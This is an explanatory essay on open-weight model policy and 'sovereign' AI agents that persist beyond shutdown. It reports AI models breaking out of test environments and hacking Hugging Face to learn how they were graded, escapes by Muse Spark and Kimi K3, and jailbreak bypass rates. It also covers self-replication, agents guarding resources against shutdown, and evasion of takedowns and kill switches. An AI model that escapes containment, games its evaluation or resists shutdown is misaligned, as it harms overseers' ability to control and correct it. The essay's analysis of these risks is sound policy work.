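# Banning Open-Weight AI Models or Living with Persistent Rogue Agents: Where to Intervene

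## Open weights, autonomous agents and the points where control is possible

An AI agent is a program built around a trained AI model that carries out many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Most agents run on an account that somebody owns and pays for, and the owner can switch them off. But some researchers and policy writers foresee agents that run on computers no responsible person controls, earn the money to pay for those computers, and reappear after a shutdown. Governments could restrict the publication of capable *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and nobody can recall, so that fewer such agents start. Or they could assume that such agents will appear whatever the publication rules are, and concentrate on identifying them, limiting what they can access and strengthening everyone else's defences.

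The dispute took its present shape in the second half of 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the company whose site hosts most published models, as Mawson (2026) reported on the 24th in *AI breaks through to the other side*. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, is dated the same day. The letter responded to the debut of Kimi K3, a strong Chinese open-weight model, rather than to the hack, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Around 1 September the policy writer Dean Ball argued in an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that agents without owners are inevitable and that banning open models would not prevent them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington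 think tank, followed in the autumn with a report on the same prospect, *Sovereign Agents*, subtitled "The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control".

### Weights, and who holds them

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A developer sets them through a long and expensive training run on specialised chips and stores them as a set of files. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model. With some suitable data, they can also train it a little further, called *fine-tuning*, to change its behaviour at a tiny fraction of the original cost.

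The developer of a *closed* model keeps those files on its own servers or on a host's. Customers send text over a network and get text back, so the developer can watch the traffic, refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up these controls by publishing the files. Even the companies behind the industry letter acknowledge that "once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control." *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a study of how to govern such releases, says that these models come with "no undo button", and that users can fine-tune a model's safeguards away on purpose and sometimes weaken them by accident. Licence terms are a weak substitute for control. Meta's licence forbade military use, but people working for the Chinese military allegedly used its models anyway.

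An open-weight release requires less disclosure than an open-source one. Many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data and much of the code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. This hardly matters for control, because outsiders can copy the model instead of rebuilding it.

Some open-weight models need specialised hardware, while others fit on a personal device (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Most of the capable ones are Chinese, and Hedlin lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. They trail the best closed models by an interval called the *frontier lag* here. Hedlin reports that in July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute put this lag at four to seven months for hacking and other cyber skills.

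### What turns a model into an agent

A model on its own only maps inputs to outputs. A chatbot answers a question and then waits. To make an agent, a programmer puts the model inside a loop. The software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a terminal for running code or a payment service. The model outputs the name of a tool and instructions for using it. The software carries out that step, adds the result to the input and calls the model again. The loop repeats until the task is finished, the money runs out or someone stops it. CNAS's *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (2026) defines agents as systems that plan and execute actions in the real world with minimal human oversight.

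A running agent depends on the weights, the computing power to run them (*inference compute*, which is much less than training takes), the loop software with its stored memory, the passwords and keys for its tools, and money. These can be in different places. The loop software is small enough to run on a cheap rented server while it calls a closed model over the network. In that case, the model's developer can stop the agent by closing one account. If the agent uses open weights, the developer has no account to close, and whoever wants to stop the agent has to find the machine it runs on.

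Here, *self-replication* means setting up a working copy on another machine, with the weights included. If an agent copies its loop software to ten servers that all call the same closed model through the same account, it has not self-replicated in this sense, because the developer can still stop all ten with a single decision.

### Rogue, persistent, sovereign

The words *rogue*, *persistent* and *sovereign* describe different things, though they often appear together in news coverage. An agent is *rogue* when it acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, or when nobody controls it any more. It is *persistent* when it keeps running over long periods despite attempts to stop it. It is *sovereign* (some writers prefer *self-sovereign*) when it is persistent and obtains its own computing power and money, so no single owner can switch it off.

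The agents in the Hugging Face incident were rogue but not persistent. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe how hundreds of them got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them on a test. No human had approved this. But their weights stayed on OpenAI's hardware, and they didn't try to find replacement computing power. Ball observes that, as a last resort, someone could have unplugged the machines. Sourbut (2026) draws a similar distinction in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*. He writes that AI systems have already broken out of containment and into other people's systems, but that full escape was still hypothetical in October.

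Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism. That is fair if the word suggests rebellion, but the definition above requires no motive, only a mismatch between what an agent does and what the people responsible for it intended.

An agent can be persistent without being rogue. For example, a criminal gang could run a fraud agent on rented servers in a dozen countries and restart it elsewhere whenever a host takes a copy down. The agent would be hard to stop, but it would do exactly what its owners want. It would not be sovereign either, because the gang pays for the servers, and the agent would eventually lose them if the gang were arrested.

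*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of sovereignty. It requires an agent to work without real-time oversight, get and spend enough resources to keep going without a fixed sponsor, be able to move or copy itself between providers, and adapt its tools and tactics when conditions change. It arranges these properties into four levels, each with its own weak point.

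At level 1 a human sponsor supplies the accounts, the computing power and the money, and ends the agent by withdrawing them. At level 2 the agent holds its own funds and breaks even, which Qu and colleagues write as

E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

where E[R] is the revenue the agent can expect over some period, and the costs are those of running the model, using outside tools, renting servers, paying transaction fees and redoing failed work. A level 2 agent pays its own way and is still fragile. It runs on one host or through one account, and the host can shut it down however much money it has.

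Level 3 removes that weak point. The agent rents new servers, transfers its keys and memory, and carries on there, so that what survives is a line of copies. The condition is a race:

λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

For the population to grow, new working copies have to appear faster than defenders remove old ones. If, at constant rates, each copy starts another every ten days on average and defenders find and close each copy after an average of five, the population halves about every week. With the two figures swapped, it doubles about every week. Defenders can therefore shrink the population without catching every copy quickly, though the rates would be unlikely to stay constant once either side began to adapt. A level 4 agent adapts by testing changes to its own code and strategy, keeping the ones that work and rolling back the rest.

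Ball judges whether a sovereign agent is rogue by its conduct. He would apply the term to an agent that supports itself by theft or blackmail, but not to a deliberately released agent that does honest freelance work and pays for its servers. The rest of the discussion follows his usage, because if lack of control were enough, every sovereign agent would be rogue by definition, and the policy question of whether to tolerate any of them would make no sense. Sovereignty also does not depend on consciousness or a will to live. Ball argues that losing money, credentials or computing power would frustrate almost any long-term objective, so a capable agent may protect them whatever its goal.

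### The chain from training to harm

For an ownerless agent to hurt anyone, several things have to happen in order, and different people stand at each step.

| Link | Who could intervene | With what |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Governments that control chip exports; developers | Export controls; limits on copying other models; safety training and tests |
| Release or theft of weights | Developers; legislators; sites that host model files | Withholding the weights; release rules; security against theft; removing files |
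| Obtaining computing power | Cloud companies; owners of machines that an agent might hijack | Customer identity checks; shutdowns; patching |
| Paying for it | Exchanges, payment firms, sellers, courts | Refusing payment; freezing assets |
| Opening accounts | Online platforms; issuers of digital identities | Verification; bans; blacklists |
| Acting on others | Likely targets; police; emergency planners | Stronger defences; investigation; crisis plans |

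Measures on training and release are *upstream control*, since they apply before any agent runs on the model. The others are *downstream control*.

Training is the stage with the fewest participants, because few organisations have the chips, but companies still disagree about what should be stopped there. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, chief executive Dario Amodei argues for keeping powerful chips out of China and for acting against industrial-scale *distillation*, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. He says that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* calls distillation an ordinary technique and supports only targeted legal remedies for its abuse.

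Open and closed models differ at the second link. Before an open model is published, one company holds the weights and can still decide to keep them. After publication, a hosting site can delete its page, but not the copies that people have already downloaded. The danger with a closed model is that an outside hacker, an employee or an agent copying its own weights out could steal the weights and then use them much as if they were open. Preventing this takes ordinary but demanding security.

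Physical and financial limits start to help defenders when an agent has to obtain computing power. Most software costs almost nothing to copy and run, but large models cost a significant amount for every hour they work. Ball regards this cost as the only built-in limit on how far agents could multiply. Cloud companies can check who their customers are, and he thinks nobody should be able to rent large-scale computing anonymously. An agent could avoid such a check by hacking into a server instead of renting one, or by using a model small enough to run on a personal device.

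Payment may offer a point of control, because an agent that holds cryptocurrency still needs someone to accept it. The wallet itself belongs to whoever holds its key, no bank is involved, and the underlying protocol offers no way to disable it. Qu and colleagues name services that already accept cryptocurrency for model access, and describe cloud services that are beginning to accept it. They also describe how earnings might be divided between a developer and the copies of an agent. All the copies could use one common wallet, each could keep its own and pay the developer a share, or the copies could keep everything. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that pay the developer to come first, since developers have a reason to build them. If so, money from the earliest sovereign agents will often lead to a person, who could cut off the funds if the copies use a common wallet.

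Account checks may be one of the more effective places to control agents. Freelance marketplaces, publishing sites and trading platforms use identity documents, CAPTCHA puzzles and QR-code logins to keep automated users out, and Qu and colleagues count these among the significant barriers to agents' long-term operation. Ball would go further and give each agent a lasting identifier, so that a platform could tell whether a responsible human is behind it.

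The last link involves the likely victims and whoever comes to help them. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research institute RAND, covers emergency response at this stage, after prevention has failed.

An agent that relies on a closed model has to pass every step of its work through the developer's servers, so the developer can still intervene when the agent rents a machine, opens an account or attacks someone. Publishing the model's weights removes the developer at the second link in the chain, and control over the later links falls to cloud companies, payment firms and platforms. An agent needs computing power, money and usually accounts, so being refused any one of them could be enough to stop it. But thousands of separate companies in many countries would all have to refuse,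 and the agent needs to find only one that will supply it without checks. Hetzscholdt (2026) concludes in *AI shutdown stops being a reliable universal control by roughly 2027–2032* that weights, credentials, money, computing power and network access should each be separately revocable.

### How much prohibition, how much acceptance

A ban on open weights can mean several quite different laws, depending on which models it covers and whether it forbids publishing them or using them. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks what such a ban would look like.

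The broadest ban would forbid publishing any weights, including those of a great many harmless models. In mid-2025 Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models, and Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded were about 400 times the size of others. Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign the industry letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), but Amodei says the company has never advocated such a ban.

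Another version of a ban would depend on a model's country of origin. In July 2026, by Anthropic's account, reports suggested that some US officials were considering barring American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. This would restrict those companies' use of the models but not the models' publication. Amodei objects that bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses, and the objection applies even more strongly to an agent with no owner.

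A third version sets a *capability threshold*, a measured level of ability above which a rule applies. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of release, with wider access for models whose developers have shown them to be safe. Amodei wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, but would exempt weaker ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. Such a testing rule becomes a ban when a failed test blocks publication.

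Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so a legal threshold adopted in Beijing would bind more of them than one adopted in Washington. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech both encouraged open source and called for "security and controllability". Webster thinks the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance the two.

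Acceptance can also range from lenient to strict. Ball is near the lenient end. He would let lawful sovereign agents trade, and would blacklist the criminal ones and freeze their assets. Even he would make it hard for any of them to buy houses or operate a bulldozer without a responsible human. A stricter government could make it a crime to release a sovereign agent but tolerate the law-abiding ones already at large. Under the strictest policy, the authorities would hunt every sovereign agent they could find but still plan for some to survive, much as they do with computer viruses. Ball thinks that outlawing all of them would drive the honest ones into crime. Someone who disagrees can still accept that a ban on open weights would not keep such agents from appearing.

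Many of these positions are compatible. A government could block publication of open-weight models above a threshold, require cloud companies to identify their customers and give lawful agents a registration number, all at the same time. The clearest conflict is over defence. Ball finds it plausible that people will need more open-weight models to protect themselves from hostile agents, but a strict enough ban on publication would deny them the newest ones.

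## The case for restricting open-weight models first

The case for acting before publication rests mostly on the fact that a developer cannot take back a model once it is published, but can still publish one it withheld by mistake. On this view, if nobody can tell in advance whether a model will support agents that survive a shutdown, it is better to risk withholding it unnecessarily.

This argument applies only to models with a real chance of doing serious harm in somebody's hands. Publishing a small model that can barely fill in a form is just as permanent, but the consequences are small. Most people who make the argument therefore end up arguing about capability thresholds rather than openness as such.

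### What a developer gives up by publishing

Besides monitoring traffic and closing accounts, the developer of a closed model can screen requests and answers with separate programs called *classifiers* and fix safeguards that turn out to be weak. These measures all depend on controlling access, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that releasing the weights ends them permanently. The remaining safeguard is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It is built into the weights, but anyone who has them can often remove it with further training.

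Users of recent Chinese models seldom need to go to that trouble. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with possible weapons uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (2026), while Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's requests but complied when AISI asked again. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed the safeguards of GLM-5.2's successor between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. That study was published through Anthropic, which competes with GLM's maker, Z.ai, but AISI and SaferAI, which have no models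 to sell, also found weak safeguards in Chinese models.

Better refusal training would improve these figures but change little else. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) notes in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust they are. In 2025, OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss for extra safety testing. The Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank that also published Özcan and colleagues' report, has counted hundreds of versions since then with the refusals removed. Researchers are working on safeguards that resist removal, but the case for restriction depends on the assumption that none will hold for now.

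When an agent has no owner, the lack of an off switch matters more than the lack of refusals. OpenAI permanently deactivated the model responsible for the Hugging Face hack, according to notes on its chief executive's remarks quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #179 Part 2* (2026). Nobody could do that to a model that thousands of people have downloaded. In Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to be able to stop running a model, or cut off customers' access to it, on request or in a crisis. Mowshowitz supports the bill and points out that it applies only to hosted models, since an open-weight model cannot have a kill switch.

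Open models can misbehave as closed ones do. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 escaped its test environment but did not break into anyone else's systems. If a downloaded copy did the same on a rented server, its developer, Moonshot, could not stop it and might never find out. Even the industry concedes, in its letter against restrictions, that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse (Xinhua, *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*, 2026).

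### Abilities that appear after release

A test before release measures what a model can do at the time, but later fine-tuning can make the model more capable. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026). As part of this, the model practised hacking tasks in controlled environments, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). AISI had found that GLM-5.2 still trailed the best closed models at hacking. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could build complete, working attacks on software flaws by itself, an ability that had led Anthropic to restrict access to Claude Mythos Preview that spring. Much of what GLM-5.3 needed was therefore already in GLM-5.2's weights, which anyone could download.

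Z.ai had skill and computing power that few downloaders have, but an older example required much less of both. It comes from a reply to *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, an early 2025 essay about powerful models running outside any laboratory. Meta released the weights of Llama-3-405B in July 2024, before anyone outside the leading companies knew how to make a model reason at length before answering. By February 2025, researchers had published about 1,000 worked examples of such reasoning, and anyone could use them to turn the old Llama into a reasoning model very cheaply. No evaluator could have found that ability in July 2024 with the methods then available.

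One commenter concluded that regulators should judge a release by the computing power used to train the model and by its *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, because neither changes as people discover new techniques. Another replied that policymakers would never adopt perplexity and that a rule based on training compute would come too late for Llama 3. The second commenter preferred to set the limit at full autonomous replication and adaptation, the point at which a model can copy itself, get resources and adjust to obstacles without help.

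A capability threshold has the advantage of directly targeting the abilities people fear. But if users can add abilities after release, a model just under the threshold may cross it a few months later, when its weights are already widely distributed. The threshold would have to be set below the level considered dangerous, and nobody has a good method for working out how far below.

The blogger Scott Alexander is less worried about this. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), he says that people with open weights can use a model but cannot improve on it as a frontier laboratory would. He is probably right if the claim is about overtaking the frontier, but catching up using published methods is easier and may be enough for a self-supporting agent.

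### One decision against thousands

Downstream control has to succeed over and over. Suppose that 5,000 groups run agents on a published model and that each has a one in a thousand chance of losing control of one for good. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one agent gets away is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^5000 ≈ 0.993

Making every group ten times as careful only lowers this to about 39%. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any large number of users. A developer that doesn't publish the weights removes all 5,000 chances.

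Some users won't be careful at all. In April 2023 an anonymous developer set up ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to destroy humanity and attain immortality. It did no serious damage. The "no plan" essay treats it as evidence that someone will eventually try every possible use of agents, however destructive. ChaosGPT was built on AutoGPT, early agent software that called OpenAI's models over the network, so OpenAI could have ended the experiment by closing an account, whereas stopping an agent that ran on a downloaded model would have been up to the developer.

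Two things weaken the arithmetic. A single escaped agent is not a catastrophe if defenders remove copies faster than new ones appear. Restricting open weights also takes more than "one decision", because every developer with a sufficiently capable model has to make the same decision. The "no plan" essay argues that if even one laboratory keeps publishing powerful models, the world runs roughly the same risk of losing control as if all of them did. A handful of developers is still far fewer than thousands of hosts, platforms and payment firms, but the developers would all have to agree, whereas the defenders can succeed despite some failures.

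Even a restriction that only delays publication has some value. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3 arrived about five months after Mythos Preview. An agent trying to persist on hijacked servers can no longer exploit the flaws that software makers repaired in between. AISI likewise treats the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. By its measurements, the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025 and had narrowed to four to seven months in mid-2026.

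### The "no plan" essay and its replies

The essay grew out of an August 2024 visit to Constellation, a research centre where many people work on keeping AI systems under control. Its author asked why nearly all of that work dealt with models inside frontier laboratories. Most of the researchers were not very worried about open models because they expected dangerous behaviour to appear first in the more capable closed models, giving the world time to stop similar models from being published.

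For that to work, laboratories would have to report the danger, experts would have to agree that it was dangerous, other laboratories would have to stop publishing, and governments would have to compel any that refused. The essay finds none of these likely. Companies had made only weak promises to disclose problems in unreleased models. Researchers disagreed about whether early experiments on deceptive behaviour should worry anyone. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was arguing that openness made models safer, and the industry had fiercely opposed even a modest California bill, SB 1047.

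The events of 2026 partly tested the essay's pessimism. Laboratories did disclose incidents, though not always quickly. MacCarthy recounts how Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, weeks after it had put the model on sale. Publication of weights did not stop. Meta still planned to release the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and Z.ai went ahead with GLM-5.3. The essay's pessimism has therefore held up rather well on the two steps that matter most for open weights.

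The essay supports most of the premises of the case for restriction, but its author opposes regulating open models for now. The author thinks a global ban would be extremely hard to pass and enforce at short notice, and wrote the essay to get people looking for alternatives while there was still time.

One commenter questioned how much open weights help a weak actor. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, seems to assume that determined states will build or steal frontier models, so the main remaining barrier is inference compute. Publishing weights gives a small group the model but not the data centre to run it on a large scale. An obvious exception, raised in the same thread, is that asking a model for weapon instructions and some help with laboratory errors takes hardly any computing power.

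An agent that must keep running lies somewhere between these cases, and AISI's cost figures suggest roughly where. AISI let models attack a simulated company network, with a budget of 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) for each attempt. At advertised prices, an attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Running a thousand agents that each used 100 million tokens a day would therefore cost about $46,000 a day with GLM-5.2 but only around $1,200 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro completed fewer steps of the attack than GLM-5.2, which itself stalled after about 11 of the 32 steps, although the network was undefended. Computing costs therefore limit how many capable agents an operator with little money can keep running, but they are a weak obstacle to running a few.

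A researcher who develops control techniques for AI companies made a different objection. He would rather have some developers, preferably the most powerful ones, run well-controlled models even if others run uncontrolled ones, because the controlled models can defend against attacks from the others and compete with them for resources. Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, took this further in an exchange reproduced in the same essayist's sequel, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* (2026). He imagined a minor laboratory publishing a strong model in 2028 and a terrorist group using it to build a biological weapon. By then, he thought, an "army of superintelligences" working for the leading companies and governments would probably find and stop the group.

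The sequel replies that this depends on monitoring most users of open models worldwide within about two years, which no single country could impose and few AI leaders will publicly defend. Anthropic's Dario Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly, while producing and distributing a defence takes years. Defenders can repair software much faster than that, so the controlled-models reply is stronger against agents that survive by hacking than against a biological attack. The reply also works only if controlled models stay well ahead of open ones. If they do, restricting open models becomes less urgent, but a restriction would help preserve that lead, so people who find the reply convincing don't have to oppose one.

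Both sides worry about surveillance but draw opposite conclusions. Mowshowitz thinks that once sufficiently advanced models are openly available, humans will either lose control or keep it by watching one another far more closely. Withholding the model, he writes, "would have kept everyone a lot more free." The "no plan" essay predicts that a serious ban would itself require severe penalties and intense surveillance, because leaked copies could be on anyone's computer. Both are probably right, but about different stages. Before a model is published, a government has to watch only a few companies with a great many chips, but suppressing files already in circulation requires watching everybody.

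### From a ban to grades of release

Mowshowitz argues that a law cannot deal with catastrophic risks such as large-scale hacking if it lets anyone publish any open model, whatever the government decides. He was discussing the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would turn several state rules on safety plans and incident reports into federal law. The first critic he saw conceded that the bill would not kill open-source AI, but called it awful because a regulator could later move its thresholds. Mowshowitz takes this as a demand that the law both prevent the harm and impose no hard restrictions, and he tells the critic to "pick at most one" of the two.

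Mowshowitz's dilemma is logically hard to fault if some open models can cause a catastrophe and the law works by regulating models. Many opponents deny the first condition. They can also reject the second, since a legislature could leave publication unregulated and fund better defences instead. Mowshowitz expects such defences to fail against sufficiently advanced AI, but his dilemma does not prove that they will, and someone who trusts them can accept the rest of his argument.

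People who accept the dilemma can also stop short of a total ban, since a law could exempt most open releases and block a few. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers that show how this might work. They set no numerical thresholds, but their release channels range from free download to no release at all.

| Form of release | Who gets access | What they can do | Control that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
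| Open download | Anyone | Run, alter and redistribute the model | Practically none |
| Verified download | Credentialed researchers | Run and alter it under security rules | The developer knows who has copies |
| Sandbox | Researchers and developers | Experiment without receiving the weights | The developer can monitor use and close access |
| No release | Nobody outside | Nothing | The developer keeps full control |

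Most current systems would probably stay in the open category. Verified download is for frontier models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value. Özcan and colleagues compare it to the way researchers apply for sensitive genetic and medical data. Verified download is the weakest of the restricted forms, since one careless recipient can turn it into an open release. When Meta shared an early Llama model with selected researchers in 2023, the weights were on the message board 4chan within a week. Mowshowitz prefers letting researchers study a model's inner workings without the developer putting the weights online, though he admits that this also carries some risk of a leak.

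The tests would target specific threats, such as a hacking campaign or the production of a pathogen, instead of general benchmarks. A developer could present its results as a *safety case*, which states exactly what is safe, gives the evidence and explains how the evidence supports the claim. Government AI safety institutes would lead the work on thresholds and test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons, and perhaps from intelligence agencies with classified data. Developers would then run the staged release, and governments would enforce the rules. Özcan and colleagues leave open who would make the final decision on a borderline model, but they say a model must stay unpublished if no form of release is safe.

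Without a common standard, developers decide for themselves whether their models are safe to release. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to carry out malicious tasks, which is a sensible way to estimate what a hostile user could do with the weights. It concluded that the model was no more dangerous than others already available. The Centre for Future Generations objects that this standard keeps changing and that nobody outside the company oversaw the decision. Every release that passes on those grounds makes the next one easier to justify. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations.

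Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 came closer to a staged release. The company held back the weights for safety testing because of the model's hacking skills and, as Axios reported in August, gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Yet by the end of September, Fasano and colleagues described the released model as having no meaningful safeguards. Staging gave defenders a few extra weeks, but it couldn't do more without an agreed test result that would have kept the weights private.

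### Who is asking for restriction

Hardly anyone campaigns for a ban on all open weights. In August 2026, Alexander looked for the leaders of such a campaign and wrote that nobody had admitted to being one. He found that most AI safety organisations had stayed quietly neutral, and he knew of none that made a ban the main focus of its activism. A few had proposed policies that would rule out open-weight AI, but they presented this as an unfortunate side effect.

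That still seems to be true. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have since introduced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which does not target open weights but would pause advanced AI development, presumably including the most advanced open models as well as closed ones. On 24 November, danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, supported halting frontier development and said this does not require banning open-weight models. He discloses that he works for a company that serves them, but his argument does not depend on that. He thinks the main danger is AI that improves itself, which takes far more computing power than users of open models have.

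Most people who want restrictions would apply them to models that fail a safety test. MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University, calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but he would outlaw any model, open or closed, that failed a mandatory safety assessment. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) would make access to the American market depend on passing such tests. Amodei also proposes mandatory testing. He says it would have to be global to be effective, and he thinks Beijing might cooperate at least against biological weapons. Mowshowitz calls open-weight frontier models unsafe and says nothing can fix this, but he accepts that people may still think the risk is worth taking.

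In the US government, the pressure for restriction comes mainly from rivalry with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the White House could sanction Chinese laboratories that publish frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE. CAISI has assessed both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Yet the administration's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models, and MacCarthy complains that they can therefore enter the American market without any prior independent check. In July, two months before GLM-5.3 came out, Nathan Lambert, who opposes any ban, predicted in his newsletter Interconnects that the government would soon block or indefinitely delay open models meaningfully more capable than GLM-5.2.

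Alexander expects some kind of ban eventually and advises safety advocates not to use their influence on it now. He argues that politicians dislike preparing for disasters and overreact after the first one, so campaigners should save their effort for dangers that might give no warning, such as a hostile superintelligence. He predicts that criminals with open-weight models will provide plenty of warning by doing a few billion dollars' worth of damage, and that governments will then panic and act. He admits that biological attacks may be too rare, and AI progress too fast, for a small attack to come before a large one.

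Alexander's plan works for models that developers have not yet published. It does much less about models that people have already downloaded when the warning comes, including the one that caused the damage. He answers that closed models will be about six months ahead and can help contain the threat. But containment at that point would be downstream control, which people who want to restrict publication first do not trust to work.

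## The case for accepting persistent agents and governing them

Dean Ball expects sovereign agents to appear whatever governments do about open weights, and he thinks containment will then be the only option left. In *On the Loose*, his essay in Hyperdimensional, he argues that people should therefore work out how to live alongside these agents. He doesn't welcome their arrival, which he says could go very badly, though he considers human extinction unlikely. He also says that releasing one on purpose may some day count as a crime.

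Ball was the primary staff drafter of America's AI Action Plan at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, then a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* in June 2026 that he was moving to OpenAI to build a team on frontier AI policy, while keeping the freedom to write publicly. A ban on open weights would remove competitors to OpenAI's closed models, so Ball is arguing against his employer's commercial interest when he opposes one. But OpenAI, whose agents broke out of a test in the summer, also benefits if the public comes to see escapes as unavoidable. A reader made roughly this complaint under the essay, calling it outrageous that people at the companies creating the danger describe it as inevitable and wait for someone else to stop them.

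### Why Ball expects every law to fail

A sovereign agent could arise in several ways. A model could escape from a laboratory during training or testing. An agent already working for a customer could break out of its computing environment and find the resources to support itself. Someone could also release one deliberately. Ball has met people, some well funded, who say they intend to do this, either as performance art or because they believe that mere computation can never be unsafe.

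Better alignment, meaning training that makes a model behave as its developers and users intend, would make accidental escapes less likely, but Ball argues that alignment is an unsolved technical problem and that nobody can impose whatever solutions exist on every AI company worldwide. Developers also can't easily leave out the dangerous abilities. Customers pay for agents that work unsupervised for long periods, and Ball expects other risky traits to come with greater intelligence even if nobody wants them. He concludes that neither a ban on open weights nor any other regulation will solve the problem.

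Ball takes his picture of a sovereign agent from Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who wrote *Self-Sovereign Agent* with Wenjie Qu and two other colleagues. His one change is to describe operational independence as an agent's ability to decide what it wants to do. *Self-Sovereign Agent* covers only agents that pursue a goal set by a developer, such as survival or steady revenue, and that change only their methods. It also assumes that the models are not conscious and still follow instructions. Under this narrower version, every agent starts with a human decision, so there is a person whom the law might deter or punish.

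Qu and colleagues consider several reasons why such agents might never appear. Developers might prefer to keep control of what they build, but Qu and colleagues argue that the main problems for a money-making agent are suspended accounts and changes in platform rules, so an agent that depends on no single platform is a better investment. Legal liability might scare people off, but it requires an owner who can be found, and someone acting from ideology or curiosity may not care. They concede more than Ball does about control by cloud companies, platforms and governments, writing that it "affects prevalence, not existence".

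Weak versions of persistent agents already exist. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account, persuaded the investor Marc Andreessen to give it $50,000 in Bitcoin. On the platform Spore.fun, agents issue their own digital tokens to raise money and can create more agents. Botao Amber Hu and Helena Rong (2026), in a paper also called *Sovereign Agents*, report that even the person who launches a Spore.fun agent cannot shut it down alone. They treat sovereignty as a matter of degree that depends on how strongly the underlying systems resist interference.

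These early agents are fragile. Most depend on a single source of income, usually the sale of joke cryptocurrencies. Qu and colleagues admit that tests of agents' earning power mostly cover isolated tasks under fixed conditions. No one has shown that an agent can stay in business for long in a real market.

Some sovereign agents will almost certainly exist, but this is less alarming than it sounds. If the Spore.fun agents count, some already exist, and the world has so far managed without special institutions for them. Ball is worried about much more capable agents in much larger numbers, which are harder to call inevitable.

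### Why he would not outlaw them

Ball judges sovereign agents by their conduct, so he would leave a law-abiding one alone. Others see the persistence itself as the danger. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) summarises CNAS's report as a warning about agents that never stop, rather than agents that go rogue on a task. People who share that view won't be much reassured by an agent's clean record, because its behaviour could change after it can no longer be stopped.

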